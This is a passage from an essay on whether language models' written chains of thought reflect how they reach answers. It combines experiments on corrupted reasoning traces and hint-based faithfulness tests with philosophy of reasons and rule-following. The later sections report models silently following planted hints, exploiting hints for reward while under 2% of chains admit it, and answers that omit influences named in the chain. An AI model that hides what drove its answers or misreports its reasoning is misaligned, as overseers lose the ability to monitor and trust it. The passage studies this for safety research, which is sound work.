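An obvious reply is that these networks had never seen a human sentence. A large language model has learned words such as "therefore" from their use in arguments, which a network cannot learn from a few hundred thousand mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues have a good reason for training from scratch, since nobody outside the companies knows what commercial models learned from, but this choice leaves open whether the result holds for large language models.

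Their appendix contains a partial test. They took Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on 50,000 loop-free mazes with logs written in English. On mazes with long corridors, a type missing from this further training, the model found a path 99.3% of the time after training on correct logs, 76.6% after training on shuffled logs and 78.2% after training on paths alone. Training on correct logs gave better results than training on shuffled logs for all five types of maze. Shuffled logs gave better results than paths alone for only one type, where both scored below 1%.

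Valmeekam and colleagues nevertheless call these results largely consistent with the others, because the model did far better after training on shuffled logs than before it. But training on paths alone improved the model by almost the same amount, so the shuffled logs added little or nothing. So the meaning of the log did matter in the experiment closest to real language models. However, this was only one model, its earlier training may have included mazes, and it did better on open caves after training on paths alone than after training on correct logs.

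Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar experiment on questions in English. In one question, a passage lists a man's employers with dates, and the model has to say where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University. In the training data, the correct steps name the relation in time and quote the relevant fact. The incorrect steps name the wrong relation and quote an irrelevant fact, but the right answer is still given after them. On such questions, a small Qwen model scored 63.9% after training on incorrect steps and 52.9% after training on correct ones.

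The same model scored 60.3% after training on answers alone, so the correct steps had not helped. This experiment therefore can't show what makes steps helpful. Steps clearly helped when the model learned to answer real search queries. It scored 3.4% after training on answers alone, 20.3% with incorrect steps and 26.3% with correct ones. Incorrect steps produced most, but not all, of the gain from correct ones.

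### Text that trains models well and reads badly

In a companion paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Kambhampati's group also asked whether the text that helps models most is the text that people understand best. They trained four models on the questions about dates, using four kinds of text: R1's own chains, short summaries of those chains, explanations written afterwards, and the correct steps from the previous experiment. R1's chains gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models.

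They then recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of text. Each person rated five examples on a five-point scale. R1's chains scored 3.31 for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion, while the correct steps scored 4.86. R1's chains scored 4.65 for mental demand, where lower is better, and the correct steps scored 2.31.

This is good evidence that developers shouldn't expect one text to serve both purposes, but weak evidence that R1's chains are meaningless. Their clarity scores were low only by comparison, and still above the middle of the scale. Summaries of the same chains scored 4.53, which suggests that much of the problem was length and digression, although the model that wrote the summaries may have tidied up some real confusion. A mathematician's rough notes would also score lower than a textbook in a survey like this. The participants had no way of knowing what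 had produced the answer, so they could judge only how clear and complete the text seemed.

### Worked examples that make no sense

In an earlier study, *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) corrupted the worked examples shown to one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct steps add 32 and 42 and subtract 35 to get 39. The corrupted steps calculate that the sister has 10 more than Leah, add 35 to make 45, and subtract an unexplained 6.

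On the GSM8K word problems, the model scored 15.4% without worked steps, 48.5% with valid ones and 39.5% with invalid ones. The researchers describe this as keeping over 80% of the performance, but that figure includes what the model could score without steps. Invalid steps kept about 73% of the gain over that score. Accuracy fell further, to 11.0%, when the steps were valid in form but unrelated to the question, and to 23.1% when they were in a random order.

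Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, addressed the objection that such tests used too few tasks and that those tasks were easy. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of especially difficult tasks, they again found similar gains from valid and invalid examples. They also found logical errors in some of the prompts that earlier researchers had used as good examples.

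These results concern the examples in the prompt, not what the model wrote, though some people take them to show that validity doesn't matter to a chain of thought. When Wang and colleagues read the model's own chains, they found that nearly all those with right answers used valid steps, despite the nonsense in the prompt. They suggest that the model learned to produce such steps in its original training, and that the examples mainly showed it what format to use. If this finding bears on the fourth position, it counts against it.

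### Dots in place of steps

If the content of a chain is irrelevant, a model should perform as well with a row of dots in its place. Wei and colleagues found no benefit from dots in 2022, but Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, built a task on which dots helped. The model must say whether a list of numbers contains three whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in 0. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

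On lists of twelve three-digit numbers, a small transformer scored 66%, close to chance, when it had to answer immediately, and 100% when dots came before the answer. The dots can help because each one gives the network another position at which to compute. One layer can add a different pair of numbers at each dot, and the next can look for a third number that completes the pair. To check that the network was using the dots, the researchers froze most of it and retrained its last attention layer to answer with fewer of them. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% with about 60% of the original number.

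Networks had difficulty learning to use the dots. Those trained only on dots stayed at about 71% accuracy. Networks succeeded when half of their training data consisted of written chains that listed the sums of pairs, which a network can compute in parallel. When later steps in the written chains depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human explanations, nearly all the networks failed to use the dots.

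Large models now benefit somewhat from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 five examples containing filler, then a new question followed by dots, letters or counting. On a task of adding two facts, Kimi's score rose from 27.3% to 35.6% with 50 counting tokens, and DeepSeek's from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots. Filler before the question didn't help, as one would expect, since those positions can't draw on a later question.

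So a chain may help partly by giving the model more computation, whatever the words are, but on some tasks it must also contribute something else. Unlike written results, identical dots carry no information back to the first layer, so Pfau and colleagues note that even a very large number of them would not be enough for problems that need many successive steps. For those problems, the tokens have to depend on what the model has already worked out.

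### Numbers that matter among words that may not

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) separates the results in a chain from the words around them. On tasks with numerical answers, removing everything except numbers and symbols made little difference, so the chain seemed to serve mainly to store intermediate results. The results didn't have to be legible either. When the researchers replaced each number with a single special token that held the same information, the model did better than with ordinary digits on one set of multiplication problems, but worse on another task, where the tokens had to hold larger numbers.

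This supports Kambhampati and colleagues on the phrasing, since a model that needs only the numbers could omit "so" and "therefore" without loss, but it counts against them on the content, because a reader would need the same numbers. *State over Tokens* (2025) takes an intermediate position, treating the tokens as a record that keeps a computation going from one run of the network to the next and advising against interpreting them as English. But reading the tokens as a computational record and reading them as English may agree in some places. In "60 + 42 = 102", the 42 might represent the product of 7 and 6 for both the model and the reader, even if the words around it do nothing. Establishing this requires changing the 42 while the model is answering, because examining the training data or the examples in the prompt is not enough.

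## Whether a verdict on validity and a causal explanation compete

A reasoning step's validity doesn't depend on what produced the step, and it doesn't show whether the model's answer depended on that step. Validity and causal explanation may still be related, but if they aren't, it makes no sense to choose between them. Many philosophers once saw people's reasons for acting as similarly separate from causes, until Donald Davidson convinced most of them that reasons and causes are more closely connected.

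### Reasons that are also causes

Suppose Gilbert kneels because he has decided to propose to Gertrude. In the early 1960s, many philosophers thought that an explanation like this makes sense of an action without naming its cause. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, which gives the example, credits Davidson with overturning that consensus, beginning with his 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes".

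Davidson pointed out that people can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose Anna visits her rich uncle in hospital. She is fond of him, and she also hopes he will remember her in his will. Either reason would make sense of the visit, yet she may have gone only for the money. If so, her fondness doesn't explain the visit, even though it is real and would have been a good reason to go. Davidson thought the difference had to be that only the hope of money caused her to go.

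Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, outlines the resulting theory. A person's main reason for an action always consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, and a suitably related belief, and this reason is a cause of the action. Critics objected that causes and effects must be logically independent, whereas the description of a desire to turn on the light mentions turning on the light. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causes connect events. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the event it describes as the cause still caused the fire.

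However, causation isn't enough. In a 1973 essay, Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the slip, and they would have been a reason for letting go, but he did not let go for that reason, or even on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The reason must cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out how. *Reasons for Action* (2011) attributes some confusion about reasons to his theory and offers a different account that aims to preserve the proper role of the agent's own reasons.

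A language model could produce something similar. Suppose it has to choose one of four answers and writes a valid argument for C, but a quirk of its training means it tends to pick C after any long text. If an experimenter cuts the argument in half, the answer changes, so the argument did cause the answer. But it did so through its length, and unrelated text of the same length would have had the same effect.

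### Having a good argument and relying on it

Davidson was writing about actions, but the same distinction applies to conclusions. Philosophers use the term basing for the relation between a conclusion and the reasons for which someone actually holds it. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* (2010), introduces it with two jurors who have followed a murder trial closely. The evidence shows that the defendant is guilty, and both jurors believe it. One believes it because of the evidence, and the other because the defendant looks suspicious. Both have a good argument available, but only the first knows that the defendant is guilty.

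Many philosophers had concluded that a belief is well founded if the person has good reasons for it and bases it on them. Turri argues that this leaves out how the person uses the reasons. His example is about basketball. Mr. Ponens and Mr. Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. From these two premises alone, both conclude that the Spurs will win. Ponens uses modus ponens. Lacy uses a rule that Turri calls modus profusus, which allows any conclusion r to be drawn from any two premises p and q:

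| | Rule | What it allows here |
|---|---|---|
| Ponens | From "if p then q" and p, infer q | The Spurs will win |
| Lacy | From p and q, infer any r | The Spurs will win, the Spurs will lose, it will snow in July |

Lacy's conclusion follows from his premises, and he holds it because of them. Turri adds that the premises don't cause the belief in a deviant way, and that Lacy sincerely believes they are an excellent reason for the conclusion. His belief is still badly founded, because he would have been equally willing to conclude that the Spurs will lose.

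Philosophers dispute whether basing a belief on a reason requires the reason to cause the belief. In 1971 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a lawyer who believes that his client is innocent because of a tarot reading. The lawyer then discovers a complicated argument for the client's innocence and sees that it is sound, but only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Lehrer thought the lawyer knew that his client was innocent, so his belief could be based on an argument that did nothing to cause or sustain it. Turri takes no side, since his own example works either way. But even if Lehrer is right about knowledge, the lawyer would have believed in his client's innocence just as firmly if the argument had failed, and anyone deciding whether to trust him about another client would need to know that.

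None of this assumes that language models have beliefs, because the same questions arise about their answers. A valid chain of thought shows that a good argument for the answer exists, but only evidence about the process, such as the effect of altering a number in the 17 × 6 example, can show that the model's answer depends on that argument. Turri's example shows that even this test can miss a flaw, because an answer may depend on the right premises while the model combines them in a way that would allow almost any conclusion.

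One way to find out is to change the premises. If the Spurs are going to play the Lakers instead, Ponens will draw no conclusion from what he knows, but Lacy may still announce that the Spurs will win. We can't tell the two men apart from a single answer, but we probably could by asking a series of well-chosen questions. The American philosopher Saul Kripke asked whether any series of answers could be long enough.

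### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagines a sceptic who doubts that anyone has ever meant addition by "plus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out the argument in detail. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57, and is now asked for 68 + 57. She answers 125. The sceptic says that the answer should be 5, because in the past she was using "plus" for a different function, called quaddition:

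x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both addition and quaddition. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but he questions whether she was committed to giving that answer. He asks for a fact about her past that makes addition the rule she was following.

She might say that she learned a general method for adding two numbers, which is to count out two heaps of marbles, put them together and count the combined heap. The sceptic answers that she may have meant "quount" by "count". Quounting a heap gives the same answer as counting it, unless someone made the heap by joining two others, one of which had at least 57 marbles, in which case the answer is 5. She could explain "count" by a further rule, but the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too.

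Kripke thinks the sceptic's hypothesis is wild and surely false, but he argues that some fact must then make it false, and that this fact is surprisingly hard to find. The argument matters for language models because people who explain an answer by the model's internals usually want to say which rule the model follows and where it went wrong. Suppose a model answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19, and keeps making mistakes of this kind. The table compares three functions it might be computing. The third adds in columns but never carries a ten from the units.

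| | 12 + 10 | 19 + 19 | 68 + 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 22 | 38 | 125 |
| Quaddition | 22 | 38 | 5 |
| Addition without carrying | 22 | 28 | 115 |

A researcher could describe the network as adding incorrectly, by repeatedly failing to carry, or as computing the third function perfectly. Both descriptions fit all its answers and every number inside it. Only the first contains a mistake, because there the researcher assumes that the network is supposed to add.

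Kripke made the same point about ordinary machines. Burgess (2016) explains it in *Kripke on Functionalism*, using the transcript of a 1984 lecture. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physics has no term for what a thing is supposed to do. A jammed gear is a physical fact, but it is a fault only relative to some programme the machine should be running. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) describes this as a circle. We have to set aside a machine's breakdowns to know which function it computes, but we can't recognise a breakdown without already knowing that function.

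We can still say that 28 is the wrong answer, because a user who asked for 19 + 19 wanted the sum, whatever rule the network was following. That standard comes from the user's question. Kripke's argument causes trouble only for the further claim that the network made an error by its own standards. So researchers who hope to replace human standards with facts about internals can't do so completely, because calling part of the computation a mistake requires a standard.

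### What might fix the rule

The most common reply is that the rule someone follows depends on what they would do as well as on what they have done. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if dropped. Likewise, the woman in Kripke's example meant addition because she would have answered 125 if asked earlier for 68 + 57. This reply rules out quaddition as Kripke first defined it. Researchers can check what a language model would have answered by restoring an earlier version and asking it.

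The sceptic can respond by raising the threshold. Some numbers are too long for a person to take in during a lifetime, and some are too long for a model to take in at all. A function that matches addition up to that point and gives 5 afterwards fits everything the person or model would ever do. Simon Blackburn answered that dispositions reach further than circumstances allow. A glass would break on a planet of Alpha Centauri, though it would decay before it got there. Perhaps a person would likewise give the right sum for enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) relates, that the glass could be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas the person would need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say she therefore has the potential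 to be world champion now.

Mistakes are a bigger problem for this reply, and they matter more in practice. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to answer 28. If her dispositions determine what she means, then she means the third function in the table and never makes a mistake. Jared Warren proposed counting only what people are stably disposed to say in normal conditions, for instance when they are not drunk or exhausted. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* objects that this works only if normal conditions guarantee that the person isn't misapplying some other function. It seems hard to describe such conditions without saying that she means addition, which is what the reply was supposed to explain. For a language model, it isn't even clear what normal conditions would be. If a model adds short numbers correctly but makes mistakes on long ones, those mistakes may be normal for it.

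Another reply appeals to what a thing is for. A pocket calculator that answers 28 is broken because its makers designed it to add. Burgess notes that we overlook Kripke's problem in such cases because we are not dealing with an object that "just fell from the sky". The reply doesn't extend to people unless we assume that a god designed the human brain and revealed his intentions. Language models fall in between. Their developers want correct sums, so we can judge the answers by that purpose. But the developers did not write the procedure that produces those answers, and nobody intended Claude 3.5 Haiku to work out 36 + 59 by two parallel paths.

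Training history doesn't settle whether a circuit's function is addition or quaddition, even if we say that a circuit has the function for which training preserved it, as biologists say that hearts are for pumping blood. Training contains finitely many sums, so a circuit that computes quaddition, with a threshold above the largest number in the training data, would have earned the same rewards.

David Lewis thought that the simplest response was right. Someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas someone who quadds has to do something different, and nothing in the person corresponds to that difference. This is good advice for researchers, who could look for whatever a network would need to detect the threshold at which it switched to 5. If they found nothing, it would be perverse to prefer quaddition. But Boghossian doubts that any notion of naturalness covers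 both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke's sceptic also already grants that addition is the more sensible hypothesis, and wants to know what makes it true.

Kripke, who attributes the idea to Wittgenstein, proposes that we stop looking for a fact that makes someone mean addition by "plus." We may instead say that she means addition when enough of her answers agree with ours. A model that adds as reliably as we do might then count as meaning addition, but because it belongs to our community of adders and not because of anything found inside it.

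The dispute is unresolved, but its consequences for chains of thought are limited. The sceptic's argument applies to people as much as to machines, so it gives no reason to think that models are worse than people at following rules. It also doesn't affect most causal findings. If suppressing a feature changes the answer from Austin to another state capital, it does so however we interpret what the model means.

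### What is computed, how, and in what

The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to distinguish such descriptions. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that we must describe any information-processing device at three levels to understand it. He illustrated the levels with a cash register.

The top level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds, and Marr explained why it should by listing what shoppers would think fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel the purchase. Together these conditions pick out addition. The middle level covers how the device represents numbers and the procedure it follows, such as adding digits from right to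 left and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. As Burgess says, one machine may carry a one by turning a gear and another by sending an electric pulse.

A statement at one level doesn't compete with a statement at another. "It gave 95 because 36 and 59 make 95" and "it gave 95 because the pulse reached this transistor" can both be true, and each explains something the other doesn't. Verdicts on validity belong at the top level, which concerns what the right output would be. Findings about features and circuits belong mostly at the middle level. The levels also observably affect each other. A pupil who forgets to carry will get 85 for 36 + 59. A procedure like Haiku's could also give 105 if its estimate were too high. Both answers are wrong because they are not the sum, but the errors have different causes, and one should expect different errors next from the pupil and the procedure.

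A model's text can conflict with the facts about its internals when it makes a claim about the middle level, as Haiku's account of carrying the 1 did. Many steps can be read either as part of the working or as a report of the model's internal process. "So I carry the 1" is fine as a step in a worked sum but may mislead a reader who takes it as a report.

Marr's scheme fits language models less neatly than cash registers. A model that is adding is also predicting the next token, and both describe what it computes. Which description to use depends on what someone wants to know. The scheme also doesn't solve Kripke's problem, because its top level includes a judgement about what the device ought to compute, which the two lower levels don't supply. But it helps explain why we need both a verdict on a model's steps and an account of how it reached its answer before we can say that it reasoned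 well, just as Turri needed both to distinguish Ponens from Lacy.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Some philosophers think that even this isn't enough. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) discusses a man who wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. The inference is quick and takes little effort, but Boghossian regards it as something the man does. He proposes the Taking Condition, which, as Smithies quotes it in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, requires a thinker who infers something to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion "because of that fact".

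Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, argues that one thought can cause another because of its content without the thinker inferring the second from the first. His example is a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", next thinks "But there is so much suffering in the world". The man isn't inferring the suffering from the fun, and it would be silly to criticise him for a bad argument. Boghossian thinks this isn't inference because the man has no sense that the first thought supports the second.

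The condition faces an old difficulty, which Lewis Carroll presented in 1895 as a conversation between Achilles and a tortoise. Suppose the man needs to accept that "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet" together support "the streets are wet". If he has to reason from this belief too, he will need another belief about how to use it, and so on forever. Boghossian replies that in basic cases people simply see that the conclusion follows and can act on this without further reasoning, just as a tennis player who intends to use a backhand for balls on the left doesn't have to deduce each time that the ball calls for one. He adds that in quick inferences the taking is tacit, like the knowledge of someone who unlocks a phone while thinking about something else.

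Other philosophers would drop the condition. Wright (2012) does so despite agreeing with Boghossian about much of the problem. Smithies argues that the condition can't plausibly account for all the knowledge that people ordinarily gain by inference. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes a different test, which is whether a theory of inference can explain why it is odd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so". The test is based on the similar oddity of asserting something while denying that one believes it.

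Boghossian is interested in inference as something for which we can hold the thinker responsible. His view rules out inference by machines because, he says, we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, though we may hold their designers or users responsible. This reason has little to do with how machines work. He says he chose this notion of inference because it matters for judging whether people are rational. Someone who only wants to know whether an answer rests on good grounds could reasonably choose a notion that leaves responsibility out.

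*Inferential transitions* holds that a system implicitly takes its premises to support its conclusion when it moves between sentence-like mental representations under the guidance of rules built into its architecture. Explicit taking also requires that the thinker be disposed to endorse the move. A language model might come close to meeting these conditions, but its vectors may not be sentence-like in the relevant sense. It also acquires most of its rules in training, so whether it qualifies depends partly on whether learned weights count as architecture. Its endorsement of a step when asked would be weak evidence of the disposition that explicit taking requires, since models can agree with a user's suggestion for other reasons.

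Researchers could test whether a model's conclusions depend on something that tracks whether the premises support them. They could look for an internal state that differs between steps that follow and steps that don't, suppress it, and see whether the model then accepts bad steps as readily as good ones. If it did, that would be good evidence that the model's conclusions normally depend on such a thing. The claim that base models use the same circuits for valid and invalid conclusions, if correct, would be evidence against this for base models. Boghossian could accept a positive result and still say that the model isn't inferring in his sense, because he also requires that the thinker could have reasoned differently if that had seemed better.

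## Tests of whether the stated reasoning produces the answer

Researchers have two main ways to test whether a model's answer came from the reasoning it wrote. In a hint test, they add a cue to the question and check whether the chain of thought mentions that the model used it. In a text intervention, they keep the question the same, edit the chain and check whether the answer changes. Neither requires access to the network's internals. In published results, different models mention using the cue anywhere from 25% to 90% of the time, partly because researchers run and score the tests differently.

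### Planting a cue

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. A researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and this time the model answers C. The professor's opinion presumably made the difference. If the chain of thought gives that opinion as a reason, the model has disclosed the hint. If it argues for C from the facts of the question alone, it hasn't. Over a set of questions,

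disclosure rate = (switches to the hinted answer where the chain admits the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

Researchers exclude answers that don't switch from the calculation, because the hint may have had no effect on them. Most papers call the resulting figure the faithfulness rate, but it measures only how often the text reports one influence that the researchers already know about.

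Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured option, but their chains of thought rarely mentioned these features.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. In a separate experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but fewer than 2% of their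 chains mentioned doing so.

These figures are low, but models without training in long reasoning seem to do worse. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* compares the two kinds of model on monitorability, which is roughly how much a reader can learn from the text about what the model is doing. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7%, while the larger non-reasoning model Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9%. When the cue was an answer from an unethical source, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 percentage points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many chains also left out the cue when it was misleading and the model kept its correct answer.

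### Changing the text

A disclosure rate doesn't show whether the rest of the chain affected the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters. They cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. If it already gave the same answer as with the full chain, the remaining sentences had not changed the answer.

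The researchers also had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. After the other model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the altered sentence.

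The table shows four of the eight tasks. The last two columns give roughly the share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over the places where the researchers made the change.

| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Chain cut short | Mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
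| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied heavily on its chain of thought for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. On logic questions, its answers often depended on the chain even though accuracy barely rose, perhaps because the model's arguments led it to wrong answers about as often as to right ones.

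Lanham and colleagues used two further interventions to check for computation that isn't written out in the chain. Replacing the chain with dots did not improve accuracy, although some later models do benefit from filler. Rewording the chain left accuracy about the same, so the model was probably not relying on information encoded in the exact phrasing.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which tests whether the pattern holds for other models, reports that in their results a model with 13 billion parameters depended most on the text, while smaller and larger models depended on it less. More questions are easy for a more capable model, so it needs the text less often, which makes the decline in large models less worrying. In general, the text reflects the process better when a model can't do the task without written steps.

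A model can also score low on a text intervention even when its chain accurately describes how it reached its answer. It may keep its answer because it corrected the inserted mistake, as in the 17 × 6 example. If the network worked out the answer before writing anything and then described that working accurately in the chain, cutting the chain short would not change the answer.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* tries to measure whether a model depends on the steps that its argument says it depends on. For each step, the method identifies which earlier steps are needed to derive it. It then estimates how much those steps help to predict what the model writes next (D₂), and how much the other earlier steps add (D₁). The unfaithful share of the chain is

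D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

In the derivation of 17 × 6, the final addition needs the two products. If an earlier remark about the user's homework deadline also shifted the model's prediction, that influence would count towards D₁. Across mathematical and multi-step questions, a high value for the answer itself was associated with greater uncertainty about that answer. Both quantities take the question as given, so a model that copied its answer from a hint in the question would not score badly for doing so. This measure therefore can't replace a hint test.

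### Twelve models and six hints

Until 2026, researchers had run hint tests on only a few reasoning models at a time. Young's *Lie to Me* covers twelve open-weight models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option.

Five of the hints were text: a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the hinted option in an earlier conversation, an answer key inside what looked like metadata, a statement of what the automatic grader would accept, and an answer supposedly taken from the key without permission. The sixth reordered the options so that the wrong one always came first.

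The text hints produced 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4 then read each chain and judged whether the answer depended on the hint. Young also used a more lenient method, which passed any chain containing a telltale phrase such as "the professor said" and sent the rest to three other language models for a vote. The table gives the disclosure rate under each method.

| Model | Developer | Strict judge | Lenient method |
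|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | AI2 | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | StepFun | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | Baidu | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | NVIDIA | 60.9% | 67.4% |
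| OLMo-3-7B-Think | AI2 | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Model size, measured as the number of parameters used per token, explained only 7% of the variation in strict rates in a linear fit, and QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think differ by almost 25 points at the same size. Young concludes that training method and model family predict disclosure better than size does. That may be true of training, but the evidence about families is thin. The twelve models come from nine families, and in the three families with two models each, the pairs differ by 12 to 24 points.

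How often models disclosed a hint depended heavily on its type. According to the strict judge, they disclosed the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the grader's expectation 77.7%, the metadata 69.9%, the professor's opinion 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%. The differences can be even larger within a single model, and its average doesn't show them. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed the grader's expectation 96.4% of the time and the professor's opinion 24.2%.

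The hints may not have caused every switch, because small changes to a prompt can alter an answer by accident. Reordering the options moved models to the target in only 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If the same number of switches under the "earlier answer" hint were accidents, and none of those chains mentioned the hint, excluding them would raise the disclosure rate from 35.5% to about 50%. The same correction for the stolen answer key, which produced far more switches, would raise the rate only from 79% to 84%. This estimate is rough, since reordering the options may affect answers more or less than adding a sentence does, but it suggests that disclosure rates are least reliable for the hints that models seldom follow.

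DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young gives three possible reasons: his hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the two judges may have applied different criteria. He could test only the last on data he already had.

### What counts as admitting a hint

Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 chains by three methods in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. Searching for telltale phrases alone gave an overall disclosure rate of 74.4%, the lenient method gave 82.6%, and the strict judge gave 69.7%. The models' ranking also changed. Qwen3.5-27B came first by the lenient method and seventh by the strict one, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third.

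The lenient method and the strict judge differed most on the professor's opinion, with disclosure rates of 97.3% and 53.9% respectively. For that hint, the lenient method alone found disclosure in 883 cases, and the strict judge alone in two. A model might write that a professor favours C and that it will work the problem out independently, then reach C by a weak argument. Its chain of thought mentions the professor's opinion but presents it as irrelevant to the conclusion.

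Researchers often measure agreement between two judges with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often they agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. On the professor hint, the two methods agreed in 56.5% of cases. But one passed about 97% of the chains and the other about 54%, so they would have agreed in about 53.7% of cases if each had given out its verdicts at random. That makes κ about 0.06, barely better than chance. For the grader hint it was 0.42.

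Young doesn't say which method is correct, and the choice should depend on the purpose. A mention is enough for someone who only wants a warning that a cue was present, but someone who wants to know why the model chose C needs the strict standard. This is because a chain in which the model mentions the professor and then denies being swayed is more misleading than one that leaves the professor out. However, Young didn't compare the strict judge's verdicts with human labels, so its 69.7% can't be treated as the true value for judging the other methods.

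### What the answer leaves out

All these rates describe the chain of thought, but many users see only the answer that follows it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the chain and the answer for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where the same twelve models had followed a hint. The words appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, only in the chain in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

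Models varied widely in how often they mentioned the hint only in the chain. GPT-OSS-120B, which has the second-highest strict disclosure rate in the table above, mentioned it in 93.0% of its chains and in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it only in the chain in just 19.6% of cases. Across models, the professor was the hint most often mentioned in both the chain and the answer, at 58.8% of cases. Models mentioned the stolen answer key only in the chain in 62.7% of cases.

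Young proposes that this is a by-product of training rather than concealment, since rewards for correct answers don't require the answer to repeat what the chain said. The instruction to select exactly one option may also have contributed, because a short reply has little room for sources. The search words are a problem too, because they include "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in a long chain about chemistry that never mentions the hint. The 55.4% is therefore stronger evidence that answers omit hints than that chains mention them.

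### Whether silence is unfaithful

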